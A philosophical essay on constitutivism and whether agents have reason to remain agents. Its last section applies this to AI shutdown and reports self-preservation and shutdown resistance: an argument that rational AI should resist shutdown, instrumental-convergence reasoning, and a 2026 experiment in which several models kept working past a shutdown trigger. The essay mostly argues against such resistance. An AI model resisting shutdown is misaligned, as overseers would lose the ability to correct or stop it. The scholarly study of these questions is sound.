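- *What are the criteria of practical reasoning?* This is a question about what agency is. In the same spirit, someone might ask whether castling is one of the rules of chess.
- *Does a given answer to a practical question meet those criteria?* This is how an agent checks her reasoning about anything, from what to cook to whether to emigrate.
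- *Do I have reason to be an agent?* This is one more practical question, and an answer to it is correct if it meets the criteria.

The criteria are the right ones whether or not she has established that she has reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess settle which moves are legal even if nobody has a reason to play. Her reasoning is therefore not circular. Her answer determines only whether she should go on adopting the criteria, which means letting them shape what she does.

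Ferrero accepts that reasoning can be viciously circular. Suppose a logician wants to show that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q", is a good rule of inference. She cannot use modus ponens to show this, because the rule has to pass an independent test, namely whether it leads to the truth. But it would make no sense to demand that this test pass itself. Ferrero thinks that in practical reasoning the criteria of agency are the test, and particular rules of practical inference have to pass it.

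This answers the charge of circularity, but only by assuming that the standards of agency are what make a practical answer correct. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen doubts that Velleman and Silverstein have justified this assumption. Velleman compares "Why be an agent?" with "How does one win?", which is incomplete until somebody names a game. He argues that if the question is about what to choose, it concerns a move in the game of agency, so the standards of agency must determine the answer. Paakkunainen replies with the example of a chess player who will probably lose her home over a bet unless she loses the match. The rules determine what counts as winning, but the threat to her home also bears on which moves she should make.

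She makes a similar point against Silverstein. An agent has to exercise agency to work out whether to remain one, but this alone does not show that the standards of agency determine which answer is right. Similarly, someone may have to look outside to find out whether it is raining, but looking does not determine whether it is. So Ferrero has shown that constitutivists can answer the question without arguing in a circle, provided that they have another argument for their claim about what makes answers correct.

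### Self-ratification

Ferrero calls the criteria of agency self-ratifying if an agent who applies them finds that she has reason to be an agent, because they then justify her use of them in their own terms. Connie Rosati had suggested that the motives and capacities that make up agency are vindicated simply by being applied to themselves. Ferrero thinks this may be too hasty, because someone who uses the criteria of agency to assess agency may find that she has reason to be an agent or that she doesn't, depending on the criteria.

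If the only standard of agency were "carry on with whatever you are doing", and an agent asked whether to carry on being an agent, the answer would always be yes. If the standard were "do whatever takes least effort", the answer might well be no, since being an agent is hard work. Only the first standard is sure to ratify itself, but neither seems a better guide to life than the other. If such a poor standard can ratify itself, self-ratification cannot be what gives a standard its authority.

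Ferrero does not claim that agency is self-validating, and Silverstein thinks self-validation is irrelevant. He compares the constitutive norm of agency to the foundations of a building, which hold up the rest of it but do not rest on any part of it, or on themselves. If Silverstein is right, an agent who concluded that she should not be an agent would have learned something about what to do, but not whether the norm she used has authority.

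An agent might also find that she meets the standards of agency better when she does not consult them. A pianist often plays best when she is not thinking about technique, though technique still determines how well she has played. Ferrero, drawing on Railton, distinguishes the criteria that make conduct correct from the guides a person consciously follows. An agent who had reason to stop consulting the criteria and rely more on habit could still have good reason to be an agent.

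### The paradox of acting on a no

Suppose the criteria do not ratify themselves, and the agent concludes that she has no reason to be an agent. Ferrero argues that she would then face a pragmatic paradox, meaning that she could not act on her conclusion without going against it.

1. An agent who discovers that she is not justified in taking part in some activity ought to stop at once.
2. Suppose she discovers, by correct practical reasoning, that there is no reason whatever to be an agent.
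3. Then she ought to stop being an agent at once, which means that she ought to stop responding to reasons.
4. The reasons she ought to stop responding to include the one she has just discovered.
5. Any step she took in order to stop would be a response to that reason.
6. So she would go against her conclusion by acting on it, and she would also go against it by ignoring it.

A chess player who concludes that she should never play chess can act on that conclusion, because getting up from the board is not a chess move. An agent who concludes that she should not be an agent is more like a recruit ordered never to obey an order again, including this one, who would disobey the order by obeying it. Anything she did on purpose would be, in Ferrero's words, "one intentional action too many". Practical reason seems to require that something happen to her, not that she do anything, but Ferrero holds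 that practical reason cannot directly require that something happen.

If an agent discovers that there is no reason to be an agent, then there never was a reason, and none of her past actions was justified either. Ferrero does not find this paradoxical, since nobody can do anything about the past, but there is a paradox in what she does next.

The paradox arises only for someone who finds no reason to be an agent in any circumstances, not for someone who has a particular reason to suspend her agency. A woman who has been driving all night has good reason to take a nap, because she is exhausted and likely to have an accident. This is not a reason against responding to reasons, and it supports the steps she takes to get to sleep, such as pulling into a lay-by and setting an alarm. For Ferrero, the same is true of any exit from agency that an agent chooses because of her particular circumstances,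 even a permanent one.

Ferrero does not think the paradox counts against constitutivism, because it does not show that any constitutivist theory must lead to a negative answer. He thinks the paradox casts doubt on whether asking agents to justify exercising their agency is legitimate, or even intelligible, given the position a negative answer would put them in. By 2018 he was calling the internal question both intelligible and legitimate.

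### No reason to continue and a reason to stop

Ferrero sometimes says the agent discovers that she has reason *not to be* an agent, and sometimes that she has *no reason to be* one. The second does not imply the first. Someone walking home, for example, may have no reason to hum and no reason to stop humming.

The argument moves from the claim that an agent has no reason to remain one to the claim that it ought to stop by assuming that agents ought to give up any activity they cannot justify. This assumption is plausible for chess, because a player who has no reason to play usually has something better to do. But a person who ceased to be an agent would not go on to do something better. And if Wiggins is right that we need reasons only to opt out of our continuing lives, a person who finds no reason to continue is not required to do anything.

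Paakkunainen does not discuss the paradox, but her view that reasons for acting do not require a further reason to be an agent also bears on it. If she is right, an agent who finds that she has no reason to be an agent still has her other reasons for acting. The patient who promised to phone her brother at noon still has reason to phone him, and she would be mistaken to stop responding to that reason.

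Someone might object that if the patient has reason to phone at noon, she must have some reason to be awake and able to act at noon. She would then have a reason to be an agent, and her supposed discovery that she has none would be false. It could be true only if she had no reason to do anything, in which case she would have no reason to stop being an agent and the paradox would not arise.

Neither Ferrero nor Paakkunainen makes this last argument, which assumes that a reason to pursue an end is also some reason to take the necessary means. A critic might reject that assumption, but then, as Paakkunainen holds, the patient's reason to phone her brother does not depend on her having a reason to be an agent. On either view, if someone has no reason to be an agent, it does not follow that they ought to stop being one.

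This also matters outside the paradox, because people in despair sometimes feel that nothing gives them a reason to go on. Despair makes that judgment very unreliable, but even if nothing gave anyone a reason to do anything, nobody would have a reason to stop.

### Whether the earliest exit would be enough

Suppose instead that the agent finds a conclusive reason against being an agent in any circumstances. It is hard to imagine such a reason, but if there were one, the argument would no longer depend on treating a lack of reasons as a reason to stop.

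A natural reply is that the agent should arrange to stop being one as soon as she can. Similarly, a walker who finds that she has strayed onto private land ought to leave at once by the shortest way. She has to cross more of the land to reach the gate, but nobody finds this paradoxical.

Ferrero anticipates this reply in a note. He accepts that reason can require an agent to create the conditions for something to happen to her later, as when someone who needs to be asleep by eleven ought to go to bed at half past ten. But he denies that reason requires this of the agent in the paradox, because she is supposed to stop immediately, and not as a result of anything she does.

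Silverstein's account suggests that this is too strict. He says we can stop acting whenever we want, though we may have to act "one more time" to do so. He does not apply this point to the paradox, but it suggests that an agent who concludes against agency could take her conclusion to mean that she should act on it and then on no others. The recruit could take the sergeant's order in the same way.

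An exception for one last response to a reason, which might otherwise seem arbitrary, is supported by Ferrero's answer to the charge of circularity, though he does not draw this consequence. He held that the criteria of agency continue to determine what is correct whether or not an agent has reason to adopt them. They therefore apply to her last step, and if they favour her leaving agency, she is correct to take it.

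The principle that "ought" implies "can", which Leffler used to test theories of normative force, supports the same conclusion. Nobody can set out to obey a demand to stop responding to reasons without responding to a reason. If the principle is true, the agent is not under that demand, so step 3 is false as it stands.

A demand that an agent cannot meet might still leave her with a weaker requirement. A woman who owes a hundred pounds today but has only sixty is not required to pay money she does not have. She still ought to pay the sixty now and the rest when she can, because she still has reason to pay. Likewise, reason could at most require the agent in the paradox to stop when she can. Ferrero never mentions "ought implies can", but he comes close to this reply when he says that reason cannot directly demand happenings. If it cannot, nobody faces the demand that produces the paradox.

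The paradox could be restated without the word "ought". The agent's exercise of agency would be unjustified at every moment, including when she acted on her conclusion, and she could do nothing about that. "Ought implies can" doesn't answer this version, because this version makes no demand on her. But this version isn't a paradox. The walker is not entitled to be on the land while she walks to the gate, but she is still right to walk there. So an agent could, in principle, act on the answer no.

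The paradox and these replies might seem to depend on the fact that an agent cannot switch off her agency just by deciding to. Ferrero stressed this fact in 2018 but was cautious about whether it is true of all agency or only of ours.

But the paradox would remain even if a being could switch off its agency merely by deciding to. Its decision would still be a response to a reason, which is one more response than Ferrero's strict reading allows. The lack of such a switch does matter in practice. Because leaving takes time, an agent who has decided to leave must keep responding to reasons for a while, including any reasons to change her mind.

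### Joining and leaving

Ferrero doubts that anyone could have a reason to become an agent, because nobody becomes one by acting. He thinks the paradox might similarly show that it makes no sense for an agent to ask whether her current exercise of agency is justified, though she can sensibly ask whether to stop being an agent in the future.

If the replies to the paradox succeed, this doubt about the present loses most of its support. An agent who asks whether to be an agent now could take the question to be whether to stop being one as soon as possible, which is a question about the near future.

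Ferrero's claim about joining does not depend on the paradox. It is like Silverstein's remark that nobody wakes up for a reason. A sleeper with a train to catch at seven cannot do anything for the sake of catching it while she is asleep. Both claims can sound wrong in light of such a case, because she had a reason to wake up in time when she set her alarm the night before, and her husband may have a reason to shake her at six.

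Children are a harder case because, as Ferrero notes, people grow into full agency gradually, through a process that includes browbeating, manipulation and simple forms of argument. He also allows that a child might genuinely pretend to be a full agent before she is one, which he thinks an adult cannot do. A six-year-old who plays at running a shop, for example, may be practising a kind of decision-making she has not yet mastered.

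A child with some agency can already respond to some reasons, so she can ask whether to become more of an agent. She may have a reason to get better at responding to reasons, for example by learning to wait her turn so that her friends will keep playing with her. Ferrero could say that this is a reason for an existing agent to develop her agency, not a reason to become an agent. That seems right, but it means that, strictly speaking, his claim applies only to beings with no agency at all.

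## Whether standards that bind an agent also tell it to go on existing

Even if an agent can decide to stop being one and act on that decision, the standards of agency might forbid it. Constitutivists hold that those standards bind her for as long as she is an agent. The claim that they also require her to remain one is a different claim and needs its own argument.

### Two claims about time

The difference is clearest with the times written in. Let *A(t)* mean that a person is an agent at time *t*.

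- **(1)** At every time *t*, if *A(t)*, then at *t* she must meet the standards of agency.
- **(2)** At every time *t*, if *A(t)*, then at *t* she must see to it that *A(t′)* for some later time *t′*.

Constitutivists set out to establish (1). Claim (2) is a requirement to survive as an agent, and (1) does not entail it.

A library rule has the same structure as (1). Everyone must be quiet while they are in the library, including a reader who would rather sing. But the rule does not require her to stay until closing time. If she is quiet until she leaves at four, she has done everything the rule requires and is free to sing outside.

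Suppose that the only standard of agency is to take the means to one's ends. A woman might do this at every moment until Thursday, when she permanently ceases to be an agent. She never fails to meet the standard while she is an agent, so she has done everything (1) requires. But if she did nothing to remain an agent when she could have, she has violated (2). Since it is possible to satisfy (1) and violate (2), (1) does not entail (2).

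Statement (1) covers only the times when she is an agent, and it doesn't specify how many of those there will be. The words "at every time" can obscure this, because a standard that holds at every time may seem to need somebody there at every time to meet it.

Under claim (1), an agent can still face requirements about the future. For example, the patient's promise to phone her brother at noon may require her to postpone her operation.

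One objection to (1) is that it is too lenient, because it stops applying whenever a person falls asleep. In *Can You Escape Agency by Falling Asleep?*, Cassol Leal (2023) objects that constitutivists must then allow wrongdoing for which no agent is responsible and in which nobody breaks a norm. He argues for a notion of agency that people cannot escape by falling asleep.

Many such cases are less puzzling once we ask what the person should have done earlier, as with the patient who forgets to warn her brother. If a lifeguard faints without warning, he seems to have broken no norm. But even if Cassol Leal's notion of agency is correct, it does not support (2). If nobody can stop being an agent, nobody has to do anything to remain one, so (2) would require nothing.

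### Premises that would close the gap

A constitutivist could derive (2), or something close to it, by adding a premise to (1). There are several candidates.

- Every agent must secure its own continued existence as an agent, whatever it wants.
- The standards of agency require an agent to protect something that exists only in agents, such as humanity or rational capacities. Kant, Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith can each be read as looking for a premise of roughly this kind.
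- The standards require an agent to achieve as much of something as possible over time, and she will achieve more of it by continuing.
- The agent has an end that she can reach only by acting later, and the standards require her to take the means to her ends.

The premise about self-preservation entails (2) only because it restates (2). The constitutivist also cannot derive (2) from the fact that an agent cannot exist without its constitutive aim. Ferrero argued in 2018 that this fact would require an agent to keep pursuing the aim only if the agent were already required to secure its own existence. He thinks the constitutivist cannot answer by assuming that every aim gives its owner *some* reason to pursue it, because the authority of that principle is among the things she is trying to explain.

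Similarly, a shop that never bakes anything is not a bakery. If the owners have to keep the bakery open, they have to keep baking, but they cannot learn from the definition of a bakery whether to keep it open.

A constitutivist might instead argue that agency is valuable, so people ought to be agents. Leffler calls a related group of views partial constitutivism. On these views, we are under normative pressure to have the features from which norms come, even when we lack them. Bratman, for example, defends the norms of planning by appealing to the value of governing oneself. This could support something like (2), but the support would come from that value and not from (1). Anyone who hoped to explain all value and reasons by what agency is would then have to explain the value of agency too.

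### A permission to leave

Perhaps none of these premises is true, and the standards of agency never forbid an agent to leave. Ferrero allows that the standards might even contain a "blanket permission" for anyone to leave their jurisdiction, but he does not think this would undermine their authority. An inconsistency in the standards would be a serious problem. If an agent merely found on reflection that they permit her either to stay or to leave, her reflection would not reinforce the standards, but it would not give her any ground for rejecting them either.

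Residents of a country owe taxes while they live there, even if they are free to emigrate without giving a reason. Silverstein makes a similar comparison when he calls people who have suspended their agency expatriates, since the standards of agency apply to them again when they resume it.

The comparison with emigration works less well when the exit is permanent. An emigrant becomes subject to another country's laws, whereas Ferrero points out that someone who permanently leaves rational agency is no longer subject to any norms. This makes the decision much more serious, but it does not show that the standards forbid it.

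Leffler gives reason to doubt that a person who stopped being an agent would always be left without norms. He imagines Martians who are intelligent, weigh facts for and against what they might do, and then do whatever their beliefs and desires lead them to do. The categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology, so on Korsgaard's theory they are not agents, yet they seem to have reasons. If they do, a person who turned into a Martian would no longer be an agent, as Korsgaard understands agency, but would still have reasons of her own.

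Even a blanket permission would mean only that the standards do not forbid an exit *because* it is an exit. They might still forbid it for other reasons. The law lets people resign from their jobs, but a surgeon may not resign halfway through an operation. Likewise, a father considering a permanent exit from agency would have to weigh how it would affect his children, and that could be enough to make it wrong.

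### A condition on each act or a quantity to increase

Whether being an agent gives someone a reason to remain one depends partly on what kind of constitutive aim agency has. Some aims set a condition that each action must meet, while others are to increase some quantity. A cook who aims never to serve undercooked chicken can achieve that by closing the kitchen, but a cook who aims to feed as many people as possible has to keep it open.

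In his reply to Clark, Velleman gives the content of the aim of self-understanding as, roughly, "for every action *x*, do *x* only if I understand doing *x*". This aim applies to every action an agent will ever perform, but it does not require her to perform any more. Similarly, (1) applies whenever she is an agent but does not require her to remain one.

Clark argued in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* that Velleman's theory supports only a separate aim for each thing a person does. When Clark makes shrimp Alfredo, for example, he needs only the aim of making sense with respect to shrimp Alfredo. Velleman replies that a person must have the more general aim of doing whichever alternative makes more sense, because this aim guides her choice before she has settled on one.

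If so, the aim also applies to a choice between going on and stopping. But the agent compares these as things she might do now, given what she wants and what she is like. She does not count how many intelligible things she would do afterwards.

On this reading, the aim of self-understanding gives an agent no general reason to go on existing or to stop, though it can still count against particular decisions to give up agency, even temporarily. Imagine a woman who has spent a year planning her daughter's wedding and then books a minor operation that will keep her unconscious throughout the ceremony. She would struggle to make sense of that choice because it conflicts with what she has been working towards. She would struggle for the same reason if she had booked a walking holiday, during which she would remain an agent.

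Velleman also compares self-understanding to efficiency, in a passage that Clark quotes. A person can pursue efficiency only in the course of pursuing something else. Wanting to use less fuel per mile gives a driver no reason to drive further. If self-understanding is like this, it affects how a person pursues the things she lives for, but it is not one of them.

Suppose instead that agents aimed for as much self-understanding as possible over their whole lives. An agent who expected to make sense of herself next year would then have a reason to be an agent next year. This reason would come from agency itself, so even the contented clerk with no categorical desires could have it.

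It would still be a defeasible reason. A person with a progressive illness may expect to understand herself less as time goes on, and if confusion subtracts from her total self-understanding, living longer could lower that total. A mother who let her child die to save herself might never again make sense of her own life. Silverstein argues similarly, about Velleman's theory, that pursuing intelligibility does not always promote it and that sometimes stopping makes the most sense. Much also depends on how one measures self-understanding. If what matters is the *proportion* of her actions that a person understands, living longer does not help unless she understands herself better than before.

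This reading has odd consequences. Someone who wanted the largest total would have a reason to resent any sleep beyond what she needed to keep a clear head. A man recovering from a serious illness would have a reason to be glad that he will have more of his own behaviour to understand, but that is probably not why he is glad.

If Velleman is right that the aim of self-understanding supports its own pursuit, a person may have a reason to keep that aim while she acts. But this gives her no reason to go on acting unless she is also supposed to increase the total amount of self-understanding.

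The quantity reading would fit some other constitutive aims better. People who care about pleasure usually want more of it, not just for whatever they do to be pleasant. Silverstein imagines a theory on which all action aims at the agent's greatest pleasure. On that theory, someone with enjoyable years ahead would have a reason to continue, but someone without them might not. So even this theory does not yield (2), which applies to every agent whatever her prospects.

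### A three-day task

A purpose that takes time to complete can give an agent a more definite reason to continue. Suppose a bookbinder is repairing an old atlas. She took it apart on Monday, sewed the pages together on Tuesday and has to fit the cover on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening the atlas is in worse condition than when she started, and nobody else can finish it.

1. She intends to finish the atlas by Wednesday night.
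2. She can finish it only if she is able to act on Wednesday.
3. The standards of agency require her to take the necessary means to her ends.
4. So, as long as she keeps this end, she must see to it on Tuesday that she will be able to act on Wednesday.

The conclusion resembles (2) with the dates filled in. It may require her to take care on the icy steps outside her workshop, or to turn down a hospital appointment that would leave her unconscious all Wednesday. But only step 3 comes from agency, and it applies equally to any other end. If she had volunteered for a sleep study on Wednesday, the same standard would require her to make sure she was asleep.

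Her reason to continue depends on her task. It lets her sleep on Tuesday night and lasts until the atlas is finished on Wednesday night, though it would disappear earlier if the customer cancelled the job. She could also comply with step 3 by giving up the end of repairing the atlas, because that standard prohibits only the combination of keeping an end and neglecting the means. The customer's need for the atlas and her promise to repair it count against giving up that end, but neither is part of what it is to be an agent.

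A defender of (2) might reply that agents are always in the middle of something. Most people are, for most of their lives, because they rarely have only one project, and this may be why (2) seems so plausible. But whenever someone is an agent, (2) requires her to be one later. Nobody can comply with that forever, so its defenders would have to add "as long as she can". Even then, (2) would apply to someone who had finished or handed over everything she had set out to do, and her purposes would not explain why she had to remain an agent.

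### Reasons without a reason to be an agent

If agency does not give everyone a reason to continue, some agents may have no reason to be agents. Enoch would infer that the standards of agency have no authority over them. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen rejects this inference by asking how a reason to be an agent would help a constitutivist.

Suppose an agent has a reason to remain one. If that reason does not come from the nature of agency, constitutivists have failed to trace all reasons back to agency. If it does, they must explain how agency gives rise to it, as they already had to for every other reason. So the reason would not help them either way, and Paakkunainen finds it hard to see why they should be worse off without it.

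She supports this with an example about colour. If there were exactly a hundred red objects in the world, we could explain why they are red by how their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with facts about the people who look at them. We would not have to show that these properties are red, or find another red object to explain the first hundred. Similarly, there might be exactly a hundred reasons, and the standards of agency might explain why each of them is a reason, even if none of them is a reason to be an agent.

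If Paakkunainen is right, (1) can be true of someone who has no reason to be an agent, and so can be true even if (2) is false. Her example also suggests a point she does not discuss. A red gate that is later painted green really was red, and the properties that made it red gave no one a reason to keep it red. Likewise, if the nature of agency makes the bookbinder's promise a reason for her, it really is a reason, even though she will one day cease to be an agent. But the fact that agency makes it a reason does not give her a reason to preserve her agency.

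The best objection to Paakkunainen's argument comes from games. The colour example shows that we can explain why some things have a property without mentioning anything else that has it. But constitutive standards usually seem to provide reasons only when there is a further reason. In her own example of a game of stealing food from children, the rules give a player no reason to take the food, and it seems only a reason to play could. A critic can therefore say that a reason to take part is what turns a rule into a reason, and that constitutivists have to show why agency is an exception.

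Paakkunainen agrees that constitutivists have to show how agency differs from games, but she says that they had to do this even before Enoch raised his objection. They need to show that agency's standards are connected to reasons in a way that the standards of games are not, and this connection need not be a further reason.

Paakkunainen sketches a possibility on which reasons are the considerations a person takes into account when she deliberates well. If deliberating well is the same as deliberating well *as an agent*, then the standards of agency determine what reasons there are. But this identity fails for other roles. Someone who deliberates well as a jewel thief pays close attention to the guards and ignores the owner's rights, and that is not deliberating well. Paakkunainen suggests that constitutivists could support the identity by showing that their account of agency agrees closely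 with our firmest judgments about what reasons people have. This agreement would be unlikely to be a coincidence if they had not designed the account to produce it.

The objection from games therefore shows that constitutivists still have much to explain, but not that they need a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen's test also applies to (2). Most people think that a parent may give up her life to save her child. A theory that requires every agent to remain one for as long as she can would imply that the parent acts wrongly, so it would do worse on this test than a theory without (2).

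## What follows for an artificial agent facing shutdown

The claim that agency is inescapable might seem to have an alarming consequence for artificial intelligence. Someone could argue as follows.

1. A rational agent cannot disown its agency, because it can question agency only by exercising it.
2. Shutting down an artificial agent ends its agency.
3. So a rational artificial agent has reason to resist shutdown.

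The argument applies only to AI systems that are agents, and there may not be any. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, no system now in use has reasons to do anything, including resist shutdown. To test the argument, suppose that an AI system that books a hospital's appointments is an agent. On Monday, the hospital tells the system of its plan to shut the system down on Friday.

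### Where the argument fails

An agent might "disown" its agency by questioning it from outside or by giving it up. Ferrero and Velleman think agents cannot question their agency from outside, but they accept that people give theirs up whenever they go to sleep. Step 1 is true only in the first sense of "disown", but step 3 would follow only if agents could not rationally give up their agency. The standards of agency apply to the booking system until Friday, but that doesn't mean they require it to be running on Saturday.

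Enoch denies that the inescapability of agency gives its constitutive standards any authority. Silverstein accepts their authority but thinks an agent can have reason, by those standards, to stop being an agent. If Paakkunainen is right in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, an artificial agent that books appointments could have excellent reasons to book them without having any reason to be an agent.

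Kantians might have more sympathy with the conclusion, though for a different reason. If the system can recognise moral demands and act on them, then deleting it removes some morality from the world. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines whether an agent without feelings could count as a person on a view that John Rawls developed from Kant. On this view, the most important thing about us is our capacity to act on moral considerations and to live by our deeply held values. If the booking system had that capacity, the hospital might owe it a justification for shutting it down, whether or not the system resisted.

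Velleman's objection to trading one's agency for benefits would apply if the system welcomed deletion to escape dull work, but much less clearly if it accepted deletion because it had begun to make dangerous mistakes. Smith's theory might even favour accepting deletion in the second case, since it holds that a well-functioning agent cares about other agents' rational capacities as well as its own. Korsgaard's argument from our animal nature does not apply to the system, because it has no hunger and no living body to maintain.

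On the attachment view, whether the system has reason to keep running depends on what it cares about. Suppose it cares about patients being seen on time. If the hospital's new software will book appointments just as well, that concern gives the system no reason to go on. If the new software is worse, the system has some reason to want a delay, and it could act on that reason by telling the hospital.

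### Gewirth's argument applied to machines

Few philosophers have applied constitutivism to AI. The clearest attempts draw on Gewirth's argument and aim mainly to protect people. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposes using the argument to restrain machines at least as autonomous and rational as humans. He points out that no machine, whatever its intelligence or goals, can square the circle with ruler and compass. He hopes that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle, which requires agents to respect other agents' freedom and well-being, could similarly bind any machine that acts for purposes and reasons about them.

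People violate Gewirth's principle every day, whereas nobody has ever squared the circle, so the comparison with geometry is not quite right. Kornai admits this, and says that contradicting oneself is only mildly painful and that people function well enough while doing it. He also worries that a machine might not recognise humans, from how they behave, as agents whom the principle protects.

If the argument did bind the booking system, the system would have to claim freedom and well-being for itself too, which might include not being deleted. *Precautionary Reasoning and AI Survival Strategies*, a conference abstract from April 2026, recommends treating a system as an agent when we do not know whether it is one, unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to another agent. Even then, the abstract lets human safety override the system's claim to continue, so people may shut it down when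 the two conflict unless a less restrictive measure would be enough. If Beyleveld is right that agents can waive these rights, the system could also give up its claim.

### Pauses, endings and retraining

"Shutting down" an AI system can mean several things, though Step 2 treats shutdown as one kind of event. A developer trains a model, which is stored as a large set of numbers called weights, and then runs it. Many copies, called instances, can run at the same time, and each may have its own record of what it has been doing.

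The hospital might save the booking system's state on Friday evening and restart it from that state on Monday. This pause is like the patient's general anaesthetic, except that the system depends on somebody to restart it. If nobody ever does, the pause will turn out to have been a permanent exit from agency.

Suppose instead that the hospital runs one instance for each clinic and closes the instance that serves the eye clinic. Whether this is an exit from agency depends on whether the agent is the instance or the model. If each instance is an agent, one agent has ceased to exist, but if the agent is the model acting through all its instances, it has only stopped doing one of its jobs. Korsgaard's theory suggests a way to decide, because she thinks an agent has to unify itself into the single author of its movements. Instances that share no memory and make no plans together do not look like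 a single author. But if the eye clinic's instance leaves notes for the others and they carry on with its plans, the case for treating them as one agent is stronger.

Deleting every copy of the weights is a permanent exit, whichever of these is the agent. Keeping the weights is harder to assess. If the agent was the model, it is dormant and somebody could run it again. If the agent was the eye clinic's instance, a new instance started from the same weights would lack its record of the past year, and might be a different agent, just as an identical twin is a different person. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, therefore concludes that the case for preserving weights to help models directly is weaker and "more philosophically fraught" than it first seems.

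Retraining changes a system's weights and may change its aims. If the hospital retrains its system to put urgent cases first, the system still acts for reasons afterwards, so it remains an agent. It would stop being one only if retraining destroyed its ability to act for reasons. Retraining might nevertheless replace one agent with another, as some people think would happen to a person whose memories and character changed completely. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract with AI systems, argues that when a system develops its own character by adjusting its weights, we should regard it as continuing to exercise its agency, not as being replaced. That seems plausible for changes the system makes itself. When a developer imposes a change, the system's agency might survive the change but did not produce it.

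Even if the argument from inescapability worked, it would give an artificial agent no reason to resist changes to its aims, as long as those changes left it an agent.

### Accepting shutdown as something an agent does

Cooperating with a shutdown can be an exercise of agency. Between Monday and Friday, the booking system might finish the urgent bookings, hand over its waiting lists and warn the staff about a double-booked surgeon. It would do these things for reasons, and could do them well or badly. Losing its agency on Friday would be the outcome of what it did, as unconsciousness was for the patient.

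A system with some wish to continue might still choose shutdown, rather than merely submit to it, because its preferences can depend on what it is asked to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates this with his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat the thing, but its conditional preference, given that he has asked, is to drop it. Likewise, the booking system might prefer to continue if nobody objects and to stop if the hospital asks it to. In stopping, it would be doing what it prefers in those circumstances.

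An agent's reasons for accepting shutdown also matter. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a model constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, for an AI assistant that puts its own rational excellence first. Under this constitution the assistant must not "will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation rather than reasoned termination". The assistant could still accept shutdown for good reasons, much as Velleman objects only to some grounds for ending one's agency. But an assistant that put its own excellence above helping people might too readily decide that a particular shutdown was not reasoned, and the paper's title describes such a system as an existential risk.

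### Stopping by a single command

Ferrero said that nobody can end her agency just by deciding to. This is also true of a software agent that can stop itself with a single command. After deciding to stop, the agent must still act by sending the command, and the computer then halts it. A patient who presses a button to start her own anaesthetic is in the same position, except that she waits longer for the result.

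An engineer could remove the separate act of sending the shutdown command by adding a program that monitors the system's reasoning and halts the system the instant it concludes that it should stop. This would be about as close as anything could come to leaving agency by decision. Ferrero's argument that agency is inescapable would still hold, because the system would have reached its conclusion by weighing reasons.

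A system that stopped the moment it decided to would have no chance to notice a mistake in its reasoning afterwards. This matters little if it is only pausing, since the staff can restart it. But if its conclusion would trigger the deletion of its weights, the engineer has a good reason to build in a delay.

### Survival as a means to other goals

The best-known argument that AI systems will resist shutdown comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), and it does not use the idea of inescapability. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, including a drive toward self-protection. Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". The reasoning is that, for a very wide range of goals, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if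 it continues to operate. The booking system, for example, has the goal of filling appointments, and it will fill none after it is shut down on Friday.

Like the bookbinder's reason to be able to act on Wednesday, this reason comes from a particular goal. If the argument from inescapability worked, every agent would have a reason to survive, whatever its goals were. The instrumental argument also supports a prediction about what systems will do, and that prediction could be true of a system that was not an agent and had no reasons. A philosopher can therefore reject the argument from inescapability and still worry that AI systems will be hard to shut down.

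Thorstad thinks the instrumental argument needs more support than it has received. A system may have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's preferences, may conflict with staying in operation. Even if survival serves one of its goals, we can't predict that it will resist shutdown without knowing how it weighs them all. People who worry about human extinction also need to show that systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would lead to a catastrophe, which would frustrate many of the goals a system might have. This is less reassuring if the system fails to predict how much harm it will do.

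Thorstad also examines a more formal argument by Elliott Thornley. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves from six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning that an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get the button pressed. So the result doesn't show that agents in general will resist shutdown, because what an agent does depends on which future it prefers.

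One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Many people also care about following the rules they accept. An honest referee may badly want her home town to win and still refuse to help it, because she cares about how it wins. If the booking system were similarly opposed to interfering with its own shutdown, the proof would not apply to it.

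### An experiment on shutdown

In a study published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested how models behave when told they are about to be shut down. Thorstad calls the study the most comprehensive assessment so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models mathematics problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

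The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The researchers then varied the instructions.

- When they told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.
- When they added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs.
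- When they said that shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

These results are hard to interpret because the researchers had asked the models to solve the problems, and a shutdown would leave some unsolved. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and studied its written reasoning. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished once they made clear that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning that.

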